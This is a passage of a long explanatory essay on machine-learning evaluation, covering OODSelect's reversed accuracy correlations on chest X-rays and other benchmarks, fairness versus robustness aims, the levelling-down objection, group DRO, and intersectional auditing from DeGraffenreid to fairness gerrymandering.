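| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
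| Camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models learned from four public collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The paper's figures for this case do not quite match. Its main plot gives correlations of 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, while its appendix gives 0.85 and −0.46. Its summary table rounds the subset's share of the images to 75%. The evidence for a negative correlation is stronger on a slightly smaller subset of 50,000 images (70%), where the correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is −0.87.

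Smaller subsets give stronger correlations on other datasets too. On the camera-trap data, where models were trained on images from three locations and tested on images from a fourth, the correlation is −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. The rank correlation is only −0.22, though, so the stronger correlation depends partly on a few models.

The sketches show hardly any reversal, since the subset is tiny and the two measures have opposite signs. Hospital 5 is uncertain for the same reason, although the rank correlation is −0.71 on a smaller subset of 15,000 images. The wording of the published abstract fits these mixed results. Salaudeen and colleagues write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of pooling, instead of the preprint's "is often".

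CivilComments, the comments dataset in WILDS, comes from a 2019 fairness paper by Borkan and colleagues on measuring unintended bias in text classifiers. Across all the comments, models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are almost perfectly correlated, but OODSelect found a subset of almost half the comments on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. OODSelect did not use the labels for the demographic groups that comments mention, so this doesn't establish that more accurate models do worse on comments about any one group.

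### Whether a search would always find something

A determined search of 70,000 images could surely find some on which weak models happened to beat strong ones. Miller and colleagues' theory also allows the linear trend to fail when someone chooses the test data with knowledge of the models, as OODSelect does.

To test whether luck alone could explain the result, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models for the search, 20% to tune it and the last 20% only for the final measurement. The negative correlations come from that last set. If each model's answer on each image were a coin flip, the search could still pick images that the weaker models happened to get right, but the correlation would be about zero on new models.

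Those models could still resemble the ones in the search, as two sizes of the same network do. So the team repeated the test with models from entirely different architecture families than those used in the search. The correlations became weaker, but the X-ray result held. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full data, so shrinking the test set does not by itself reverse the correlation.

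The team concluded that OODSelect was not simply collecting hard images. Difficulty could have explained the result, since mislabelled images, for instance, would penalise good models by counting their correct answers as errors. But on the images that models most often misclassified, correlations were usually near zero.

The check using the hardest images is less convincing than the others. An image that every model gets wrong cannot produce a correlation in either direction, which is probably why many of the smaller subsets have a correlation of exactly zero. Some larger subsets of hard images did show a reversal. The 7,500 hardest X-rays had a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose. Among images from hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest had a rank correlation of −0.74, while the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had +0.26.

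Better evidence against mislabelling comes from the team's tests of vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can classify images without training on the benchmark. For these models the correlations on the OODSelect subsets were positive, from 0.62 for the everyday photographs to 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for the tumour images. If most labels in the subsets were wrong, better vision-language models should have scored worse on them too. This inference is weaker for medical images, on which general-purpose models may largely be guessing.

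Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that vision-language models are robust. Both the "familiar" and "unfamiliar" images are out-of-distribution for a model that trained on neither, and both are in-distribution for one whose training data included the whole public benchmark. Still, the result suggests that the reversal comes from what models learn from a particular training source and is not a fixed property of the images. A team that uses a general-purpose model without further training can't assume that the model is weak on the published subsets.

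### What a large subset means

The correlations in the X-ray result do not show that better models are worse for 77% of patients. In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. That claim is also stronger than the correlations support, for two reasons.

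First, a correlation describes a tendency across hundreds of models, many of which nobody would deploy. At −0.3 the tendency is weak, so the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy may be far from the worst on the subset. A hospital choosing between three good candidates would need to compare those three on the subset.

Second, a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, but not how far. For example, a subset might contain 100 images that every model gets right and 20 on which accuracy drops from 80% for the weakest model to 60% for the strongest. Accuracy on all 120 then drops from 96.7% to 93.3%. If the models in between fall close to a straight line, the correlation is close to −1, even though stronger models do no worse on 100 of the 120 images. Large subsets may contain many images that every model gets right.

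The safer reading of the X-ray result is that the upward trend on the full dataset depended on the other 16,433 images. Without them, higher accuracy on familiar X-rays did not predict higher accuracy on the new ones, and if anything predicted lower accuracy. This is still a serious problem for anyone choosing a model by its pooled score.

The X-ray subset has about the same share of images with no abnormality as the full set (39% and 38%), so the reversal doesn't come from a different mix of healthy and sick patients. The team found significant differences between the two sets in sex, race, some pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) and the presence of support devices. From comparisons like these, the team reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A difference in who appears in the subset is only indirect evidence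 for that claim, which could be tested directly by scoring the models on those patients alone.

In the camera-trap data, the subset tends to contain partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded images tend to show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. Most datasets lack the records needed for even this much description. The team tried using AI models to describe the subsets, but the results were poor. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for a set of sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday photographs.

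OODSelect has a practical weakness compared with an audit such as Gender Shades. A hospital can check whether a new patient is over 65, but not whether the patient belongs to an OODSelect subset, because the search for that subset requires the correct diagnosis.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

If shortcuts do harm models, why do pooled benchmarks so rarely show it? Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

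Suppose cows stand on grass in 95% of the training photographs and in 90% of the photographs from a new region. A model that looks for grass gains accuracy in both places. The test counts as OOD because the backgrounds have changed, but the shortcut still works, and models' accuracies in the two places fall on a rising line when plotted against each other. To penalise the shortcut, a benchmark needs data in which grass is uninformative or points to the wrong animal. The paper derives the conditions under which a change in the data will expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show the line, which implies that they are poor tests of whether a model uses shortcuts, though they may be useful for other purposes.

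ColoredMNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour helps predict the label, makes the difference easy to see. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on three versions, two in which the colour usually agrees with the label and a third in which it usually disagrees. The standard methods it compares kept high accuracy on the first two and did badly on the third. Adding another training domain with the usual link between colour and label left a wide accuracy gap between the worst and the typical domain, while adding one with the opposite link made the gap much smaller.

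This argument also explains why ordinary training did well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. On a benchmark where grass is still a useful clue, a method that ignores it gains no accuracy by doing so. The two explanations are also compatible. A benchmark can contain many examples on which the shortcut fails and still show a rising line, because the other examples outweigh them. OODSelect is a way to pull out the examples on which the shortcut fails.

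A falling line can also have causes other than a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful signal about the label, can make in-distribution and OOD accuracy correlate negatively. Spurious features can add to the effect but aren't necessary for it. Nobody has identified the feature responsible in the tumour images, so it is better to treat the reversal there as established and its cause as open.

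Some researchers would not call a correlation "spurious" if it helps on the new data as a whole. The OODSelect paper, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, discusses this view and cites Wenzel's study for it. If grass identifies cows in nearly every place where people will use the model, looking for grass is sensible. I find that hard to dispute where only the average matters. But a link between gender and occupation may also hold in most data from most places, and a recommendation system that relies on it will fail the same people everywhere.

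### Gaps in level and reversals in ranking

Fairness work had anticipated part of this. Gender Shades showed that one model can have very different error rates for different groups. OODSelect looks for groups where the better of two models on the pooled data is the worse one. Finding such a reversal requires scoring at least two models on the same group, while a gap in error rates can be measured with one model and two groups.

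A large gap between groups and a drop in one group's accuracy can each occur without much of the other. If a new model raises accuracy from 95% to 97% for one group and from 70% to 75% for another, the gap is 22 points, but the new model is more accurate for both groups. In the hospital example, the older model's gap was only 10 points, and evaluating that model alone would not have shown that its replacement would be less accurate for the smaller group.

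Product rankings in the audits sometimes differed between the pooled results and the results for one group. Gender Shades, for example, found that Microsoft had the lowest pooled error but Face++ did better on darker-skinned men. The audits could not show whether this was a pattern or a quirk of one product, because they compared only three products from three companies and the training data was unknown. Newer research compared hundreds of models trained on the same data and found that higher accuracy on that data predicts lower accuracy on part of the new data.

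Splitting the data by a known characteristic won't always reveal a reversal either. In Miller and colleagues' satellite data, each model's out-of-distribution score was already its accuracy in the region where it did worst. Plotted against in-distribution accuracy, these scores still fell close to a rising line, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better in their worst regions.

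Object recognition is an intermediate case, since better models help every region but help some much more than others. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, a 2019 study, had already found gaps in accuracy between countries and income groups. In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) asked whether progress was closing those gaps. They tested 98 models, from older networks to recent ones trained on up to two billion images, on two collections of photos of household objects taken by people around the world. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions.

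On DollarStreet, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on images from both Europe and Africa, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe, and the gap between the two regions grew from 5.4 to 19.1 points. Some of that growth may be arithmetic, since a model with low accuracy in both regions can't have a large gap between them. Even so, general progress did not even out performance across the two regions.

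On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap, so the gap widened on only one of the two datasets. The ranking of models did not reverse on either dataset. Someone choosing a model for African households would still do best, on average, to pick one with high ImageNet accuracy.

Richards and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap. Most standard techniques for improving robustness reduced it on one dataset and increased it on the other. Retraining only the last layer of one model on DollarStreet images worked much better. Its average accuracy on held-out DollarStreet images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Such a large gain is unsurprising because the model had trained on images from the same collection. The gap also fell on GeoDE, from 4.9 points to 1.6, which is more informative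 because the retraining used no GeoDE images.

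## Deciding what the evaluation is for: equality between groups or reliability everywhere

Retraining on DollarStreet photographs raised a model's average accuracy and also narrowed its gap between regions. Teams often have to choose between these aims, though, because one model may have the smallest gap between groups, another the best score for its worst-served group, and another the best average. If a team decides which of these matters only after seeing the scores, it can justify almost any model.

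### What to settle before testing

Barocas and colleagues list the choices designers should make before running an evaluation. One is whether to show that a disparity exists or to find its cause. The American Civil Liberties Union only wanted to show a disparity when it tested Amazon's face recognition software. Researchers who compared five commercial speech recognisers also wanted to know why the products made more errors for Black speakers. They could not see inside the products, so they had Black and white people say the same words. Because the words were identical, the extra errors probably came from the component that models sounds, not the one that models how words relate to each other.

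Designers also have to decide whose experience they are measuring. ProPublica examined the risk scores that COMPAS had given to particular defendants. NIST's face recognition tests estimate what could happen to anyone the software is used on, and this kind of evaluation is usually harder to design.

In a confirmatory evaluation, evaluators state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could produce a difference in performance, such as lighting or pose. An exploratory evaluation is a search for patterns that deserve a proper test. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so difficult. The distinction also applies to robustness. OODSelect's search through chest X-rays was exploratory, while scoring the same models on a fresh set of patients with pleural conditions would be confirmatory.

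Who runs the evaluation also matters. Outsiders have more credibility and can go ahead even if the developer objects, but they usually see only a system's outputs. Developers can test individual components, and can do so before release, but they rarely publish the results. Either may miss failures by testing too small a part of the system. A face identification test that uses only images in which a detector has already found a face will miss every failure of the detector. A laboratory test of a face-scanning gate leaves out the guard who decides whether to accept its result.

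### What happened when product teams tried

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) tried a version of this process with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams planned an evaluation in two workshops, held two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged these teams to keep planning between workshops, but none of them discussed the evaluation during that time.

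Choosing a metric often exposed a disagreement about what the product was for. One team built software to detect fraudulent money transfers. Government auditors wanted a strict model, while the transfer companies did not want it to flag almost every client. A participant said the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team sided with the companies, which were its customers. The people whose payments the software might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion.

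The teams could not test every group they had to consider, so they had to rank them. They weighed how severe the harm might be, but also how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity would be and how much the market was worth. One team considered British English speakers because a fix would be quick, though Madaio and colleagues doubt that this group gets especially poor service. Privacy rules made demographic data hard to obtain, and several teams thought of collecting it from their own colleagues, who were unlikely to resemble their users.

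Funding was hard to get because managers wanted evidence of a disparity before they would pay for the evaluation that could provide it. Most of the workshop teams built language products, and all of the participants were volunteers, so the findings may not hold everywhere. But volunteers are probably more committed to this work than most, which suggests that other teams would find it at least as hard.

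### What each field wants

Fairness researchers study what an organisation owes the people its system affects. They focus on groups with a history of disadvantage or with legal protection, because a disparity that harms such a group may compound an existing injustice. They often treat a performance gap between groups as wrong in itself, even if the system works reasonably well for both.

Researchers study robustness to learn whether people can rely on the model. Any domain can matter, including one with no social meaning, such as images from a new scanner. Performance gaps between domains help find weak spots, but a cautious user is satisfied once the model reaches a minimum acceptable score in every domain.

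The best argument for equality is that nobody knows in advance how well a system could work for a given group. The best-served group's score is evidence of what is achievable, so a gap suggests the developer could do better for the other groups, unless the task is harder for them or their base rates differ. Equality also ties the interests of powerful customers to those of weaker ones, since a company that must serve everyone equally well cannot stop after satisfying its largest market. A minimum standard offers less protection, because whoever sets it can set it low.

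The best argument for reliability is that an error such as a missed tumour harms the patient even if the software makes the same error just as often for everyone else. Requiring a minimum level of performance everywhere also protects people whom no list of disadvantaged groups would include. For example, the tumour model in WILDS performed far worse for patients at a new hospital than for the rest, although patients at one hospital are not a protected group.

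### Choosing between three models

Suppose 90% of cases come from a majority group and 10% from a minority, and a team must choose one of three models.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 79% | 79% | 0 | 79% | 79.0% |
| Z | 97% | 83% | 14 | 83% | 95.6% |
| W | 98% | 75% | 23 | 75% | 95.7% |

Equality picks Y, worst-group accuracy picks Z and pooled accuracy picks W.

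In 1,000 cases, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, W makes 43 errors and Z makes 44. Switching from W to Z adds a net nine errors in the majority, or one per 100 cases, and removes a net eight in the minority, or about one per 12 cases. Pooled accuracy counts every error equally, so W scores slightly higher. Z would score higher if the minority supplied more than one case in nine.

A worst-group rule ranks the models, so it always produces a winner or a tie, while a floor only separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. With a floor of 80%, only Z passes. With a floor of 75%, all three pass and the team needs another way to choose. With a floor of 90%, none passes, and the team should not release any of them. Selecting the model with the smallest gap or the highest average can't rule out every model in this way. The team should set the floor before it sees the scores,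 because afterwards it will be tempted to set the floor just below the worst score.

### The levelling-down objection

In 1,000 cases, choosing Y over Z adds 162 errors for the majority and four for the minority, and the only thing it achieves is equal error rates for the two groups. In philosophy, levelling down means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. According to the levelling-down objection, such a change is not an improvement in any respect, so a theory that favours it must be flawed.

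Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness research levels down by default. They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients, so it misses a larger share of their future cancers. The developer can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". The software then misses fewer cancers, but more healthy people have unnecessary scans. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms, and some of the gap would remain. The developer could still close it by changing uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk". This would help no Black patients, and some white patients would lose the follow-up care that might have caught their cancer.

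Developers can do this without intending to. Many fairness methods look for the most accurate model that treats groups equally on some measure. Changing an uncertain prediction loses little accuracy, since it was quite likely to be wrong anyway, and both groups have uncertain predictions. Bringing the worse-off group all the way up would mean overriding confident predictions, which loses more accuracy. The most accurate way to make the groups equal is therefore to raise the worse-off group partway and lower the other.

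Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran a lightly modified version of the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. One sex's score rose and the other's fell on all three measures they tried. That doesn't prove needless harm, because lowering one score is sometimes the only way to raise the other. They cite stronger evidence from Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall while reducing average recall for every group. Using such a method is the same as choosing Y over Z.

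A report that gives only the gap would make Y look like a success. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gaps as a warning that a system may be harming one group, but object to using them to select a model. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's score alongside the gap, before and after any attempt to reduce the gap.

### Replies to the objection

Strict egalitarians accept that their view favours levelling down. They think inequality is bad in itself, so Y is better than Z in one respect even though Y helps nobody. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also care about people's welfare. A pluralist can say that Y's equality has some value, but not enough to outweigh 166 extra errors. This is a good defence of caring about gaps between groups.

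Levelling down is easier to defend when people compete for something. If two groups want the same university places, taking away one group's unearned advantage helps the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American college sports, where equality may require some cuts because most colleges could not afford to fund every programme as generously as the leading men's teams. The same defence could apply to a hiring tool, but it does not apply to cancer screening when there are enough follow-up appointments, because finding one patient's tumour then takes nothing away from another patient.

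Levelling down can also be a form of protest. When a lawsuit sought to block same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state's law was clear. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Developers could similarly make a product worse for the majority to force their company to improve it for the minority. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this could be justified, but they think most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional and goes unnoticed, so it can't work as a protest. Levelling down can also be motivated by opposition to equality, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after it was required to desegregate them.

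*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends equality between groups as a way to detect structural injustice, not as a complete account of a just outcome. The paper accepts that equality rules can level down, even when built around a minimum standard. If a rule requires the same share of each group to reach some minimum, a system can satisfy it by pushing people below that minimum in every group. The paper suggests also requiring each group as a whole to reach a minimum level.

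Similarly, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. Setting the baselines is then an important decision. If the team already used W and took its scores as the baselines, it could not switch to Z, because the majority's score would fall by one point.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group. Making a group worse off never helps to satisfy it. They tested one on census data by requiring a model to predict a high income for at least a certain share of each group. As they raised the requirement, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. This approach usually reduces accuracy more than standard methods do for the same degree of equality, and the published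 curves come from the training data, so they don't show how well the result holds for new people. In principle, though, a cautious robustness researcher would use the same kind of rule.

### The worst-group objective

The worst-group rule resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), by Hashimoto and colleagues, applied this idea to machine learning systems that people can stop using.

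Suppose a voice assistant often mishears people with a particular accent. Some of them stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the assistant may then get worse for those who remain. Meanwhile, the pooled score can improve. If the minority's share of W's cases fell from 10% to 5%, W's pooled accuracy would rise from 95.7% to almost 97% with no change to the model.

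Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that developers had no demographic labels. Their method looks for the weighting of the training examples on which the model does worst, and trains the model to do better on it. A limit keeps the weighted data reasonably close to the original. If the limit is loose enough, then for every group above a certain size, the allowed weightings include one that puts all the weight on that group. Good performance on the worst weighting therefore guarantees good performance for every such group, even though nobody has identified them. However, the method can put too much weight on noisy outliers, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) mention in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*.

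Hashimoto was also an author of the paper by Sagawa and colleagues, which applied the worst-group rule to groups that researchers have already labelled. Their method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, *p*(g) for group g's share of the training data, and *L*(g, θ) for the model's average loss on that group, where loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The two objectives are:

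Ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the sum over groups of *p*(g) × *L*(g, θ)

Group DRO: choose θ to minimise the largest *L*(g, θ) of any group

The second objective does not depend on group size. In the waterbird data, the 56 images of waterbirds on land can matter more than the 3,498 images of landbirds on land if the smaller group's average loss is higher.

This objective did not work by itself on large neural networks. These networks can fit their training data perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero for every group and leaves nothing to improve. The model still makes many errors on new examples from some groups. Sagawa and colleagues solved this with stronger regularisation, either penalising large parameter values more heavily than usual or stopping training early, to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage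 points across three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy varies by dataset. In experiments for a later version of their paper, Creager and colleagues found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 24.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.0. Most teams would accept the first trade, but whether to accept the second depends on what the system is for.

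Group DRO also focuses training on the group with the highest loss, regardless of the cause. If one hospital's doctors label scans carelessly, the loss there will stay high whatever the model learns, and training will keep focusing on that hospital and give the others less weight.

### Groups as environments

Creager and colleagues noticed that many fairness and robustness methods have the same mathematical form. Both use a variable, *e*, which represents a person's demographic group in fairness research and an environment, or domain, in robustness research. The table lists the main parallels from the two versions of their paper.

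| Aim across all values of *e* | Robustness method | Fairness method or criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Make average loss equal | Risk extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
| Minimise the highest average loss, with *e* known | Group DRO | None listed |
| Minimise the worst-case loss, with *e* unknown | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
| Make the same score mean the same probability | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
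| Make predictions alike for cases with the same true label | Conditional domain-adversarial training | Equalized odds |

Group sufficiency means, for example, that if a model estimates that people have a 70% risk of a disease, about 70% of them have it, whichever group they belong to. Robustness researchers developed invariant risk minimisation to make models work in new domains. Creager and colleagues showed that its training penalty also pushes a model towards group sufficiency, which fairness researchers had found hard to achieve with neural networks.

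The first row shows that robustness researchers sometimes aim for equality too. Risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss between training domains, but only because this can help the model in new domains.

The parallel fails when the task itself is unfair. Creager and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and colleagues on software that chose patients for extra medical care. The software used the cost of a patient's care to measure illness, but Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of sickness. A model could predict costs equally well for every group and at every new hospital and still underestimate how ill Black patients were, and comparing its errors in predicting cost would not reveal this.

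People may not want better performance, either. Barocas and colleagues note that some people see face recognition as a threat whether or not it works well. The people under surveillance might therefore not consider a better score on a robustness test a success.

Another difference is that robustness researchers often care about domains they have never seen. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal as minimising the highest risk, or expected loss, across all possible environments. Nobody can calculate that maximum, so researchers usually test on one environment they kept out of training. Fairness auditors can at least measure performance for every group they have chosen to cover, given enough data.

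### When the two aims help or hurt each other

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) identifies a case where the two aims coincide. It considers shifts in which base rates vary between environments but cases with the same true label look alike to the model in every environment. If the environments are demographic groups, a model that is robust to such shifts satisfies equalized odds, meaning its true positive and false positive rates are the same for every group.

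*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) gives conditions under which a fairness problem and a distribution shift problem are mathematically equivalent, so a method that fixes one should also fix the other. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy differed by less than 3% between problems that are equivalent under the theory. The theory does not yet cover tasks with more than two labels.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) goes further and defines fairness as a kind of robustness, in which a fair model remains stable when the mix of groups changes. Such stability would be useful to a hospital that doesn't know who its future patients will be. But stability isn't enough by itself, because a more stable model can be less accurate for every possible mix. Y's pooled accuracy is 79% for any mix of the two groups, while Z's ranges from 83% to 97%.

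The two aims can also conflict because researchers make different assumptions about what is wrong with the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes three common approaches and argues that they are often incompatible. Some researchers try to maximize performance for each group on data like the training data, some try to avoid a known spurious correlation on new data, and some require equal rates across groups regardless of accuracy.

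It proposes drawing a diagram of the causes behind the data and asking an expert which of them the model may fairly use. For example, the expert might decide that a model may predict illness from a patient's age but not from how easily the patient could get a diagnosis. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on data without the unfair influences, even if no such data exist. Once someone has made this moral judgement, the fairness problem becomes a robustness problem.

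Training a model for robustness doesn't reliably make it fairer. *FairSAM* (2025), a paper on classifying corrupted images, cites earlier findings that defending models against deliberately altered inputs can conflict with fairness, and that some demographic groups get less protection than others.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary training and seven specialised robustness methods, including group DRO, on intensive care records and chest X-rays from several sites. In one set of experiments, they removed some patients from the data so that the condition was more common in one sex than the other. No specialised method produced a fairer model than ordinary training without reducing overall performance. A hospital that uses one of these methods to prepare for new sites still needs to measure the gap between men and women.

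## Choosing the groups and domains to report

A team that measures the gap in model performance between men and women assumes that sex is a useful way to divide the patients. Hospital records may also give each patient's age, race, weight, ward and scanner, and the team can divide patients by any of these or by several at once. It can't report every combination, so it needs reasons for the ones it picks.

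### Where the candidates come from

Fairness auditors often start with the groups the law protects. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, so an auditor of a hiring tool would begin with those. Past harm is another reason to include a group. Chest X-ray classifiers have underdiagnosed disease more often in women, Black patients and poorer patients, according to the 2026 review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. A team testing a new classifier therefore has reason to check those groups.

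The groups and domains to report depend on the intended use. The same review considers hysteroscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the uterus with a camera. The results of software that reads these images could plausibly depend on the patient's age, the image quality and the doctor's experience, but skin tone is not a direct input. For dictation software in the same clinic, accent, dialect and speech impairments matter more.

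An auditor can report results only for groups that someone has labelled, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for skin type, so the available labels often determine which groups a report covers.

For domains, the usual candidates are the site, device, region, period and operator. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and gives an example of a device effect. One product found 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. Region can matter more. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, AI was more accurate than human practitioners (82.9% against 77.3%) in the country or city where its developers had built it. Elsewhere, AI scored 74.1% and practitioners scored 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

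Domain labels are often easier to get than demographic ones, because an image file may already record the hospital and device. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that it is still unclear how best to turn such records into domains. A hospital with two buildings and four scanners could count as one, two or four domains.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

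The best-known argument for crossing characteristics comes from an employment case. In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut its St. Louis plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. According to the Eighth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970, but employed 155 by late 1973. The layoffs removed about a quarter of the workforce and every Black woman in production except the janitor.

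Five of the women sued, arguing that the seniority rule continued the effects of the company's past discrimination. The trial court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women for years, though those women were white. It wanted the race claim joined with another race discrimination case against the company. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It warned that recognising Black women as a class could lead to new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

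The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld the result on the seniority system because the Supreme Court had just ruled that federal law protects ordinary seniority systems.

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used the case to explain what she called intersectionality. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, which can come from one direction or from several at once. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both. She may also suffer discrimination specific to Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. The trial court's approach could detect only harm that white women or Black men also suffered. Crenshaw notes that other courts had ruled differently, including one that held in 1980 that the law does protect Black women.

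The error rate for people who belong to two groups can also exceed the sum of the two groups' separate effects. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 10.7% of women, 12.9% of darker-skinned people and 6.3% of all people. If gender and skin type each added a fixed amount of error, the rate for darker-skinned women would be about 10.7 + 12.9 − 6.3 = 17.3%, but it was 20.8%. For IBM's classifier, the same calculation gives 30.6%, and the actual rate was 34.7%. The calculated rates are rough estimates because the four combinations of gender and skin type were not quite equal in size.

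Crenshaw also describes a case which shows that the right group to examine can be too small to support a conclusion. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women at the company, so she had to prove discrimination in promotions using figures for Black women alone. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

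### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose a classifier has these error rates on four groups of equal size:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| White | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all of a model's errors fall on Black women and white men, a report by race could still show a 10% error rate for each race, and a report by sex could show the same rate for each sex.

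Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else, so that it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. They found similar, though less extreme, violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments in which common fairness methods met their targets for single characteristics but often left substantial violations for combinations of them.

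Kearns and colleagues propose a rule that covers a large collection of groups at once. For acceptance rates, every group in the collection must satisfy

group's share of the population × difference between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. They give a parallel rule for false positive rates. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a group with half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. A group with a 5% share can differ by 20 points, and a group with a 1% share has no protection at all. The rule therefore finds gerrymandering among large groups but says little about very small ones.

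The collection contains every group that a simple rule based on protected characteristics can define, such as Black women over 60. It can't contain every conceivable group, because one of those would be the people the classifier gets wrong. That group has a 100% error rate, so any imperfect classifier would fail.

With *d* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^*d* groups of this kind. Going from 10 characteristics to 20 raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the data needed to check the rule. The data needed grows this slowly because the rule weights each gap by the group's share, so a small group's own rate can remain very uncertain.

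The harder problem is computation, because 50 characteristics define too many groups to check one by one. A simple rule that uses protected characteristics to predict whom the classifier accepts also picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate, so searching for violations amounts to searching for such a rule. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must find a rule somewhat better than chance whenever a good one exists. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case.

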